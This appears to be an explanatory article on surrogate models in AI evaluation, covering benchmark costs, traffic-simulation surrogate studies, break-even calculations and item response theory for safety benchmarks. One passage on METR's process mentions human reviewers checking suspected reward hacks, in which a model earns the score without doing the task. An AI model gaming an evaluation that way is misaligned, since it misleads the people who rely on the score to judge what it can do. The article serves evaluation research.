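# Surrogate models in AI safety evaluation: what they save and what they miss

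## What a surrogate model replaces in an AI evaluation

A surrogate model, or surrogate, is a learned model that predicts the result of a test and takes much less time or money to run than the test itself. Engineers build surrogates when a simulation is too slow to run thousands of times, and people who test AI systems now do the same. The test that the surrogate stands in for, called the full evaluation, may be a simulation, an expert's grade or a complete run of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps). Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run full evaluations to learn what a system can do and how it fails, but few of them can pay for every test they want. In safety testing, the worst failures may also be so rare that a surrogate has hardly any examples to learn from.

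### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with items, which are single questions, prompts or tasks. The model attempts each item in one or more runs. If the model works as an agent, a scaffold (the software around it) gives it tools and returns their results. A grader then scores the record of each run, and a formula combines the scores into a summary number.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested security agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that each hide a short string called the flag. Every model had a command line and Python, and attempted each challenge three times. The grader was code that looked for the flag in the submitted answer, and the summary number was the success rate averaged over the three attempts and then over the challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%, and its runs cost $42.47 in model usage, compared with $94.58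 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Neither figure includes servers, storage or the time of the analysts who reviewed the runs.

A summary number like this measures more than skill. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused in all 117 runs before using any tools, and any run that went over its $2.10 spending cap counted as a failure. Anyone using a surrogate fitted to these scores would have to know that it predicts refusals and budget overruns along with hacking ability.

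Evaluations also take calendar time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the length of task an agent can complete. Staff set up access to the model, choose a scaffold on a small practice set, and then launch six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory the runs take a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers must check suspected reward hacks, in which the model earns the score without doing the task as intended. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and a surrogate that removed half of the runs would leave much of the work in place.

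### What the parts cost in 2026

Every step of an agent's run needs at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps, so one agent task costs far more than one exam-style question. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected dollar costs in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records accuracy, cost and running time on software tasks (Michelini and Neubig, *The OpenHands Index*). The table gives the price of one pass, in which one model attempts every task once. In the original, the Claude column is labelled only "Claude 5".

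| Benchmark | Claude 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $2,270 | $641 | $1,453 | 517 |
| GAIA | $1,305 | $297 | $122 | 165 |
| SWT-bench | $735 | $810 | $460 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 | $935 | $760 | 500 |
| Commit0 | $674 | $64 | $300 | 54 |

In these figures, the price per task varies with both the benchmark and the model. With Claude, a task costs $1.43 on SWE-bench Verified and about $12.50 on Commit0. Gemini is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified but by far the cheapest on Commit0. A team tuning an agent pays for another pass after each change, perhaps dozens of times.

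Repeats also matter for the quality of the result. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. That paid for one attempt at each task, and eight attempts would have cost roughly $320,000. The extra attempts are needed because a single attempt can't show how consistently an agent succeeds. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts.

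Lower prices per token (the unit of text that providers bill for) have not reliably made evaluation cheaper. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that one complete run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a bundle of benchmarks, cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though the price of reading cached input had fallen by 75%.

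Limiting the tokens an agent can use is an obvious way to make an evaluation cheaper, but it changes the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated length of task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability from roughly two hours to 14. Task length here is the time a skilled human would need. A small budget mostly cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the ones that interest safety evaluators.

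Grading a model's outputs adds to the cost of running it. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, budgets $1,812 for running the models and about $1,131, or 38% of the total, for checking and judging their answers. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used a language model to grade 2,304 research reports at an average of 27 cents each, for a total of $629. Human experts cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of having oncologists label model outputs at up to $500 an hour. At $500 an hour, an expert who spent half an hour on each of 2,304 reports would cost $576,000.

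Comparing models with people is also expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with 24 human researchers at designing machine-learning experiments. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including a salary of $119 an hour, compared with $282 for an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests a budget that may reach millions of dollars a year for an organisation that wants thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities.

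### A learned function in place of an expensive one

A surrogate is a function *g* that approximates a resource-intensive function *f*. Finding *f*(*x*) for an input *x* means running the full test, so an engineer runs *f* on a limited number of inputs and fits *g* so that *g*(*x*) is close to *f*(*x*) on those inputs. The engineer then uses *g* to predict the results for inputs on which nobody has run *f*. In *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2025) looked for better timings for a city's traffic lights, using a traffic simulation as *f* and a small neural network as *g*. In an AI evaluation, *x* may describe an item, a model or the opening steps of a run, and *f*(*x*) is the score that the full test would give.

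In AI evaluations, *f* is often random. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with mixed results, a surrogate can at best predict the probability of success. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much prediction error this kind of randomness makes unavoidable. They asked language models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and re-ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. On their error scale, guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608, while a perfect predictor of each experiment's mean score would still have an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures, so judging them against an error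 of zero would make them look worse than they were.

An engineer can fit a surrogate once and keep it fixed, or retrain it during the search. To retrain it, the engineer uses *g* to pick promising inputs, runs *f* on them, adds the new pairs to the store and fits *g* again. In their retrained version, Harada and colleagues ran ten of every hundred candidate timings through the real simulator in each round. A fixed surrogate needs fewer full evaluations, but nothing corrects it if the search reaches inputs that the stored pairs do not cover. Retraining corrects errors only in the regions where *g* is used to pick inputs, so a region that *g* wrongly scores as uninteresting may never get a full evaluation.

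Surrogate models differ from less expensive tests made by hand. For example, a biologist may write multiple-choice questions about laboratory work because watching people do the work costs too much. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to testing agents. It reports that on two popular benchmarks, WebArena and TAU2-Bench, 34% and 41% of evaluation time, respectively, goes to the simulated websites or customers the agent deals with. To avoid this, it uses 324 planning puzzles that need only static files. The whole set takes between 2 and 28 hours on eight H200 processors, depending on the model.

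Nobody fitted those puzzles to the results of the full evaluations, so a score of 75% on them measures only performance on puzzles. Somebody has to check with data whether it also predicts success on real websites. A learned surrogate estimates the full evaluation's result, so a handful of full evaluations can show how wrong it is. The two approaches combine easily, since a team with both kinds of score for a few dozen models can fit a surrogate that predicts the full evaluation score from the puzzle score.

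### Four places where a surrogate can enter

An evaluator can use a surrogate to decide which benchmark items to run. The new model attempts only those items, and *g*, fitted to earlier models' complete results, estimates its scores on the rest. Skipping a larger share of items saves more, but each item that is run takes as many resources as before.

Evaluators can also use a surrogate to decide how long each run should last. An agent that keeps retrying the same edit against the same error message will probably fail, so there is little point in running it for another thirty steps. Shi and colleagues train classifiers on old runs to stop new ones early. AISI is working on the harder problem of using low-budget runs to forecast what a model would achieve on a very large budget. Evaluators have not observed the model at that budget, so they have less evidence for checking the forecast than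 for checking a decision to stop a run that is plainly stuck.

In grading, the surrogate replaces a person. Exact matching works when the answer is a flag or a number, but long free-text answers need judgement, and evaluators increasingly use a trained classifier or a language model, called a judge, to grade them. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, estimated that their best judge cost over a thousand times less than non-expert human graders, or over 400 times less if the humans earned crowd-work wages. These ratios are rough because the human figures came from a pilot with three graders on each of two benchmarks. A general-purpose language model with a grading rubric in its prompt is a borderline case under the engineers' definition, since it may not have been fitted to the experts' grades. But it does the same job as a fitted model,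 and an evaluator can test it in the same way.

The last use of a surrogate is to choose where to look for failures. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. The standard tool for this kind of random testing tries 200 inputs by default. To find most of the bugs in 200 tries, the tester has to read the documentation, work out which inputs are likely to break a rule, and generate those. A surrogate that predicts failure from the input can guide the search in a similar way.

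When a surrogate fills in missing scores, stops a run or grades an answer, its prediction goes into the results as if it were a measurement. If it only steers the search for failures, a full evaluation can confirm each failure before anyone reports it. With that check, a poor surrogate produces few false reports, but it may still miss real failures.

### What the evaluator wants to know

How accurate a surrogate has to be depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator wants an average score, individual predictions can be quite bad as long as their errors cancel out. The full evaluation is not exact either. With 500 independent items and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone gives the measured average a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A surrogate whose random error is well below that does little harm. Systematic error is worse, because adding more predictions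 does not reduce it.

A ranking, unlike a score, is unaffected by an error that is the same for every model. In September the top scores Artificial Analysis published for its index were 66, 63, 62, 61 and 61. A surrogate that scored every model five points too high would keep that order, but one that scored only the third model two points too high would move it into second place. Such uneven errors may well occur when one of the models is unlike those that supplied the surrogate's training data.

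Evaluators may also need to know whether a system has crossed a threshold, such as outperforming human experts at a dangerous or strategically important task. They need a precise estimate only when the system is close to the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than their best human experts to reach the same results, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide, but all of it lies above 1, so Opus 5.5 did better than the experts. For Fable 5.1 the estimate was 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so the result doesn't show whether it did better. A surrogate with a modest error could settle a clear case like the first but would be of little use in the second.

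The rate of a rare failure is the hardest of these quantities to get from a surrogate. If a system fails once in a million queries, a predictor that labelled every input "safe" would be right 999,999 times in a million and still miss every failure. Even a failure rate this low matters once a system is widely used. At a million queries a day, it produces an average of one failure a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63%.

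Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs, about the size of METR's, has roughly a 0.1% chance of showing it even once. Even 99% reliability, a far looser standard, is hard to measure. METR does not report the length of task that agents complete at that level, because measuring it would take many more tasks and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, an evaluator who samples at random needs about three million runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, that would cost about $5.5 million for one version of one model.

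## How to work out what a surrogate saves

A surrogate needs very few resources to make predictions, but running the full evaluations it learns from, training it and checking it also take resources. Studies of surrogates often leave some of these out. In *Green Optimization*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) counted more of them than usual. They extended their earlier work on traffic lights from one city to three and from one search algorithm to two, and measured the energy, time and memory that each part of the search used.

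### The traffic-light experiment

A traffic-light plan sets how many seconds each phase of each light lasts. A plan for the study area in Málaga has 190 of these numbers, a plan for Stockholm has 370 and one for Paris has 378. The full evaluation is a run of SUMO, a simulator that follows every vehicle (1,200 of them in Málaga) through the streets, in Málaga's case for 37 minutes of simulated traffic. The search tries to make the plan's score as small as possible:

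*F* = (travel time + waiting time + stranded × *T*) / (arrived² + *P*)

Here "arrived" is the number of vehicles that reach their destinations within the simulated time *T*, and "stranded" is the number that do not. *P* is larger when the plan gives more time to phases with many green signals.

The researchers used two standard search algorithms. A particle swarm keeps 100 plans and repeatedly shifts each one towards both its own best earlier version and the best plan in the swarm. A genetic algorithm combines pairs of good plans, changes a few numbers at random and keeps the best 100 of the old and new plans. Each run scored 30,000 plans, and the researchers ran every configuration 11 times.

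The surrogate was again a small neural network that predicted *F* from the plan. It was first trained on simulated plans, either the 100 random ones that start the search or the first 8,200. In the fixed versions, the network then scored every later plan, and the simulator checked only the final choice. The retrained versions also simulated the ten most promising plans of each new hundred, as in the earlier study. The researchers compared these four surrogate variants of each algorithm with a plain search that simulated all 30,000 plans.

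### One prediction and one whole search

The per-query saving is how much less energy and time a single prediction takes than a single test, leaving out those spent building the predictor. In Málaga, simulating a random plan took 229 joules and 4.3 seconds on average, while a prediction took about 3 joules and 0.07 seconds, so the saving was more than 98% in both energy and time. In Stockholm, where a simulation took 571 joules, it was above 99%.

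A surrogate saves less over a whole search, because the search still needs some simulations. The table shows the particle-swarm runs for Málaga, with percentages calculated from the study's published averages. The middle three columns give energy as a share of the 4.5 million joules (1.25 kWh) that the plain search used.

| Variant | Simulation | Training | Prediction | Energy saved | Running time | Memory of search program |
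|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 100% | – | – | – | 23.3 hours | 1.6 MB |
| Fixed, small set | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 97% | 43 minutes | 21 MB |
| Retrained, small set | 10.8% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 82% | 4.5 hours | 591 MB |
| Fixed, large set | 28.3% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 70% | 7.1 hours | 67 MB |
| Retrained, large set | 35.3% | 14.2% | 1.4% | 49% | 15.5 hours | 498 MB |

The remaining simulations explain most of the differences. The fixed variant with the large set simulated 8,200 of its 30,000 plans, or 27%, so it could hardly have saved more than 73% even if training and prediction had added nothing. Retraining reduces the savings further because the program fits the network again after every round. In Stockholm and Paris, the four savings were all within four percentage points of those in Málaga. The earlier study, which Harada and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024,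 covered only Málaga and used older software, but it found almost the same four savings: 98%, 83%, 70% and 49%.

A surrogate can save a different share of energy than of time. In Málaga, the retrained variant with the large set saved 49% of the energy but only 33% of the time, because training took almost seven hours but drew about half as much power as simulation. Time probably matters more for a job of this size. The electricity for the plain search cost about 25 cents at $0.20 per kWh, while the retrained small-set variant finished nearly 19 hours sooner than the plain search.

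Memory use, however, increased over a whole search. The abstract of *Green Optimization* reports a memory saving of around 99%, but that compares one prediction with one simulation. The search program's own memory use rose 13-fold in the least demanding variant and about 370-fold in the retrained small-set variant, which has to store its past results and rebuild the network many times. These figures exclude the simulator, which needs about 45 MB. Including it reduces the 370-fold increase to about 14-fold, which most computers could handle easily.

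### What happened to the traffic plans

On random plans for Málaga, the network's predictions were off by 37% on average after training on 128 examples and by 25% after training on 8,192. With the larger set, the average error was 32% in Stockholm and 16% in Paris.

The variant with the largest saving, 97%, barely improved on the random plans it started from. The retrained small-set variant ended close to the plain particle swarm while using 82% less energy. With the genetic algorithm, the same approach did worse than the plain search. Harada and colleagues think this algorithm's plans became too similar too early, so the new simulations gave the network little to learn from.

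A fixed surrogate does badly here because the search keeps the plans with the lowest predicted scores, and these tend to include plans that the network has wrongly scored as good. The next round starts from those plans and moves further from the training examples. In the 2024 study, the gap between predicted and true scores widened as the search went on. Harada and colleagues attributed this to extrapolation, or predicting outside the range of the training data. Retraining corrects such errors during the search.

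A low average error isn't enough either. In the 2024 study, the retrained networks were off by only 7% (small set) and 3% (large set) during the search. But their *R*² values were 0.11 and −0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean score. Most plans have similar scores late in a search, so a prediction can easily be within a few percent of the right score and still not show which of two plans is better.

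The estimated saving also depends on the baseline. The fixed large-set variant finished with plans about as good as the plain swarm's, but its progress stalled soon after the network replaced the simulator, so most of its success came from the 8,200 simulated plans. Stopping a plain search after those 8,200 plans would have avoided 73% of the simulations without using a surrogate. Similarly, the plain genetic algorithm in Málaga reached its final score after using roughly a quarter of its energy. The best evidence for the surrogate is therefore the comparison at equal energy, in which the retrained small-set swarm consistently found better plans than the plain swarm.

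### The break-even point

The break-even point is the number of uses after which a surrogate has saved more than it cost to build. Suppose that a full evaluation costs *f*, a prediction costs *p*, and training the surrogate on *n* examples costs *t*. After *N* uses, the surrogate has cost *nf* + *t* + *Np*, while *N* full evaluations would have cost *Nf*. The two are equal when

*N* = (*n* × *f* + *t*) / (*f* − *p*)

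*Green Optimization* does not give this formula, and the results below are new calculations from its measurements. For Málaga with 8,192 examples, training took 2,575 joules and each prediction 2.64, so

*N* = (8,192 × 228.95 + 2,575) / (228.95 − 2.64) ≈ 8,300 uses.

With 128 examples, the break-even point is 131. In both cases it is close to the number of training examples, as it will be whenever training and prediction use little energy compared with the full evaluation. Training the network on 8,192 examples took as much energy as 11 simulations, so making the examples used nearly all of the energy needed to build the surrogate.

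An evaluator who already has the examples can leave out *n* × *f*, and the surrogate then breaks even after 12 uses. The traffic searches were similar because they would have simulated their training plans anyway, which is why a search of only 30,000 plans could save 70% with a training set of 8,200.

Testing the surrogate raises the break-even point, because every test example also needs a full evaluation. With 10,000 test plans, it would rise from 8,300 to about 18,400 uses. The energy needed for a full evaluation may also change during a search. In the plain particle-swarm search in Málaga, simulations took about 150 joules on average instead of 229, perhaps because good plans clear the traffic sooner. If each training plan took 229 joules to simulate but each avoided simulation would have taken only 150, the break-even point would rise from 8,300 to about 12,700 uses, before counting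 any test plans.

Harada and colleagues calculate a different break-even point: the number of uses after which a large training set takes less total energy than a small one. Training on 8,192 examples took 2,357 joules more than training on 128, but each prediction then took 0.82 joules less. Dividing 2,357 by 0.82 gives 2,874 uses, and they conclude that a large training set is worthwhile for long searches. But this leaves out the 8,064 extra simulations needed to make the larger set, which would take another 1.85 million joules. Including them raises the break-even point to about 2.25 million uses, or 75 complete searches.

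Even that may be too favourable. *Green Optimization* attributes the drop in energy per prediction to more of the network's units outputting zero after training on more data, which reduces the arithmetic needed. But nearly all of that drop had already happened by 512 examples, and in the 2024 study predictions took about 2 joules whatever the size of the training set. If a larger training set doesn't reduce the energy per prediction, the extra energy used to build it is never recovered, and the reason to build one is accuracy.

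### A protocol for measuring a surrogate

Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization*, turned their measurements into a general protocol called PTME (precision, time, memory and energy). The evaluator sets aside a test set and runs the full evaluation on it. They then draw a training set, fit the surrogate, and use it to predict the results on the test set, recording the time, memory and energy used for the fitting and for each prediction. They repeat this with new training sets (ten times in the traffic study) to see how much the results vary.

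PTME measures precision by both the size of the errors and the ranking of the candidates. The ranking measure, Kendall's *τ*, is the share of pairs the surrogate orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. In Málaga, the average error fell from about 31% with 1,000 training plans to 9% with a million, and *τ* rose from 0.26 to 0.80, which means the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from 63% to 90%. The largest improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 plans. Spreading the training plans evenly over the possible timings, instead of drawing them at random, helped mainly at 10,000 plans, where it cut the error by two to three percentage points.

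PTME starts measuring only after the training plans have their true scores, so, like the 2,874-use calculation, it leaves out the energy and time spent simulating those plans. Training the surrogate on a million plans took about 0.09 kWh and three hours. At the averages measured in *Green Optimization*, simulating those plans one after another would take about 64 kWh and 49 days. With the simulations included, the surrogate would break even after roughly a million uses, or 34 complete searches. An evaluator who adopts PTME should also report the energy and time needed to simulate the training plans.

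The researchers also used these fixed surrogates in a particle-swarm search. More training data led to better plans, though they were still slightly worse than those found without a surrogate. Some runs ended with scores in the tens or hundreds, far worse than the score of about 1.15 for a random plan. A single simulation of the final plan is enough to reveal such a failure, so this check is worth keeping even when the surrogate's average error is low.

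### How to measure the energy

The traffic studies used the energy counters built into Intel processors, which cover the processor and the memory chips. Most large AI models run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's software reports their power use to within about 5%, according to *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2026). Neither method includes cooling or other overheads. The average data centre uses 1.56 watts for every watt of computing, so an estimate of a site's total has to add about 56%. If the overhead is the same for the surrogate and the full evaluation, it cancels out of the break-even point.

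Counting a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) can't replace measuring its energy use. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues changed the stride (how far the filters move between positions) of an image-recognition network. A longer stride reduced energy use but left the number of parameters the same.

Their paper also has a break-even calculation that includes the energy used by the trial runs. They used a surrogate to choose the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) for Google's Gemma 3, a language model with four billion parameters. After each trial, they fitted the surrogate, a statistical model, to the energy measurements so far and used it to pick the next batch size. Ten trials used 18.61 watt-hours in total. The best batch size they found, 831, used 13.95 joules less per token than a batch size of one, so the tuning saved as much energy as it had used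 after 4,802 tokens. But few people with a large workload would process one prompt at a time, and compared with a sensible default, the tuning would take more tokens to break even.

### When the full evaluation is already quick

A surrogate saves nothing if each prediction uses as many resources as the full evaluation, because *f* − *p* is then zero and there is no break-even point. Some surrogates are slow enough for this to matter, especially when the search rebuilds them after every new result.

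In *Balancing Between Time Budgets and Costs in Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms*, Rodriguez, Bosman and Alderliesten looked for the point at which surrogates start to help. They ran one search algorithm without a surrogate and with each of four surrogates on 55 artificial problems, each with two goals to trade off. The problems take almost no time to compute, so the researchers measured how long the algorithm and its surrogate took, then added an imaginary time for each full evaluation, from 6 milliseconds to about 105 minutes. They compared the results under total time budgets from 16 minutes to almost 23 days.

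On the researchers' hardware, the search without a surrogate usually did best when a full evaluation took less than 0.384 seconds. For slower evaluations, the best surrogate depended on how many evaluations the budget allowed. With up to a few hundred, the most elaborate surrogates usually did best, including Gaussian processes, which estimate their own uncertainty but take a long time to fit. With several thousand, much simpler surrogates did better, including one that just copies the score of the nearest example. The time threshold was about the same in a medical application, in which the researchers matched scans of seven cancer patients using a simulation of how organs deform, but no difference between the best and second-best methods in that test was statistically significant.

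The 0.384-second threshold will not carry over to other hardware or surrogates. An agent run that takes minutes is well above any similar threshold, but a benchmark question that a small model answers in a fraction of a second may not be, especially if the surrogate is itself a language model.

### Energy in language-model evaluations

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the GPU energy of complete evaluations. They ran 86 downloadable models on seven benchmarks, testing many of the models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Switching Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models, to a more compact number format saved 7.8 kWh on each pass through the seven benchmarks, or about $1.56 at $0.20 per kWh. Hardware costs an evaluator far more than electricity. The main graphics card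 in their comparison of machines, and others of equal throughput, cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power.

The results show that the number of tokens or questions skipped is a poor measure of energy saved. Ranking two models by the tokens they generated gave the wrong order for energy use in 18% to 24% of pairs. Turning on thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. In very long answers, each of the last tokens took two to five times as much energy as each of the first, so skipping the questions with the longest answers saves more energy than skipping the same number of other questions.

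Savings can also depend on whether questions are run in batches. In the Gemma 3 experiment, a batch of 831 prompts produced 38 times as many tokens per joule as single prompts. A surrogate that needs each answer before it can choose the next question has to run them one at a time. If it cut a benchmark to 5% of its questions but used 38 times the energy per token, it would use almost twice as much energy as running every question in one batch. This is an extreme case, and choosing questions in groups would avoid most of the loss in efficiency.

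Yang and Armour did not use surrogates. Work on shorter evaluations tends to report its savings in other units. For example, *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) reports cutting local testing from an estimated 200 days to about seven. It used fixed random samples, such as 280 of the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so there was no surrogate to build. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state which unit a method saves. An automatic grader, for instance, may save hours of human review even though the tested model still answers every question.

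The break-even formula also works for benchmarks, with a small change. The training examples are now the results of *n* calibration models, which are models already tested on every question. Each new target model skips a share *s* of the questions. If every model costs about the same to test, and training and predictions cost little, the surrogate breaks even after *n*/*s* target models.

It can take many new models to recover the set-up cost of a surrogate. *Scales++* (2025) describes an earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, that learned from the results of 319 models. If its developers had paid for all 319 evaluations, and the method let each new model skip 80% of the questions, they would have had to test about 400 new models to recover the cost. *Scales++* reduces the set-up cost 18-fold by choosing questions according to their content instead of earlier models' answers. Public leaderboards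 can remove most of the cost if they publish each model's result on every question as well as its total score.

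## How to run fewer test questions and predict the rest

A leaderboard that publishes each model's result on every question gives an evaluator a table with a row for each calibration model, a column for each question, and a 1 for success or 0 for failure in each cell. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a target model's results on a few questions are evidence about its results on the rest. The evaluator has to choose which questions to run and fit a function that estimates the full score from those results.

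The simplest alternative, which needs no table, is to draw items at random, run the target model on them and report the average. With *n* items and a true success rate of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5.7 percentage points for 50 items and a success rate of 80%. A surrogate fitted to the table is worth using only if it estimates the success rate more accurately than this average does with the same number of items.

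### The item response model

Many surrogates of this kind come from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The two-parameter version describes each model by one number, its ability *θ*, and each item by two, its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*. On a safety benchmark, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

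*P*(safe) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly that chance changes with ability. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty responds safely 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to separate the two models.

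The evaluator fits all these numbers to the table, then keeps the item parameters fixed and estimates only *θ* for the target model. Some items help with this much more than others. Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow down *θ*:

*I*(*θ*) = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

An item's information is highest when the outcome is most uncertain, at *P* = 50%. Doubling the item's discrimination quadruples the information at that point. An item that the model will almost certainly handle safely provides very little information, because the evaluator can already guess the result.

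Adaptive testing applies this formula after every answer. The program starts by assuming average ability, *θ* = 0, and runs the item with the most information at that value. It then re-estimates *θ* from the answer, picks the remaining item with the most information at the new estimate, and continues until the budget runs out. The estimate also uses a prior, the assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a prior, a single safe answer would push the estimate to infinity.

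Here is an invented benchmark with three items:

| Item | *a* | *b* | Information at the start (*θ* = 0) | After a safe answer to A (*θ* = 0.52) | After an unsafe answer to A (*θ* = −0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The program runs A first. If the target model responds safely, the best next choice is the harder item C; otherwise, it is B. Suppose the model responds safely to A and unsafely to C. The estimate of *θ* drops from 0.52 to 0.41. Its standard error, which started at 1, falls to 0.75 after A and 0.67 after C. At *θ* = 0.41, the model has a 60% chance of responding safely to B, so the predicted score for the whole benchmark is (1 + 0 + 0.60)/3, or 53%.

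These standard errors are valid only if *θ* accounts for everything the items have in common. If ten prompts all ask about poisons, a model may fail them together because of a gap in its training on that subject. The ten answers then contain less information than the formula implies, so the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error indicates.

### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested this approach on safety questions. For four benchmarks, they used results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard where language models grade the responses, and counted a response as safe only if it got the top grade. For the two multiple-choice benchmarks, SafetyBench and WMDP, they ran 29 models themselves. WMDP asks about biology that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as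 safe.

They held out ten models at random, fitted the item parameters to the others, and ranked the ten using only a subset of items. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits.

The table compares three ways of choosing items. The adaptive method picks them separately for each model. The fixed subset is the same for every model, and the researchers built it by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced their uncertainty about the calibration models' abilities. Most rows show the smallest number of items they tried that let the adaptive method reach a correlation of 0.90. The adaptive method never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where they stopped at just over 3,000 items.

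| Benchmark | Items in full | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

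The AIR-Bench result is the most striking because six prompts are about 0.1% of the benchmark. But the advantage over random choice nearly disappears with 38 prompts, where the adaptive method reached 0.94 and random choice reached 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items. The adaptive method soon uses them up, while a larger random sample includes some by chance. Using six adaptively chosen prompts therefore saves 5,688 prompts relative to the full benchmark, but only 32 relative to a random sample of 38.

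On HarmBench, random choice did as well as the adaptive method from the start. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method was ahead at 19 items, by roughly 0.71 to 0.46, but random choice caught up at about 68 items and reached 0.90 at about 556. The researchers also scored the random items with the item response model and again got 0.97, so the weak result came from the choice of items, not the scoring. One possible reason is that only 19 calibration models remained after the split, so each item's two parameters had to be estimated from 19 answers. But WMDP had equally few calibration models, and the adaptive method did slightly better than random choice there.

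A bad selection rule can do worse than choosing items at random. One of the fixed subsets contained the items with the most total information across the calibration models. On Anthropic Red Team, its correlation was 0.68 with 51 items, compared with 0.78 for random items. This rule doesn't account for overlap between items, so it can pick many that separate the same few models.

It is also hard to tell in advance which benchmarks will benefit. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items, because the adaptive method can help by selecting a few very informative ones. This check worked for AIR-Bench, but the variation was lowest on SimpleSafetyTests, where the adaptive method had a clear advantage, and among the highest on SafetyBench, where it did worse than random choice.

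The financial saving on questions like these is small. Running all 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP cost about $100, or less than $3.50 per model for 12,708 questions. Skipping agent tasks that cost dollars each would save far more, but the study did not include any. Agent benchmarks also tend to have only a few hundred tasks, and few models have complete results on them, so their item parameters may be harder to estimate.

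### What a rank correlation leaves out

Two rankings of ten models can differ considerably even when their correlation is 0.91. If a subset of the questions ranked the fourth-safest model first and kept the other nine in order, the correlation would still be 0.93. If it swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, the correlation would be 0.94. Either mistake could matter to someone choosing which model to release.

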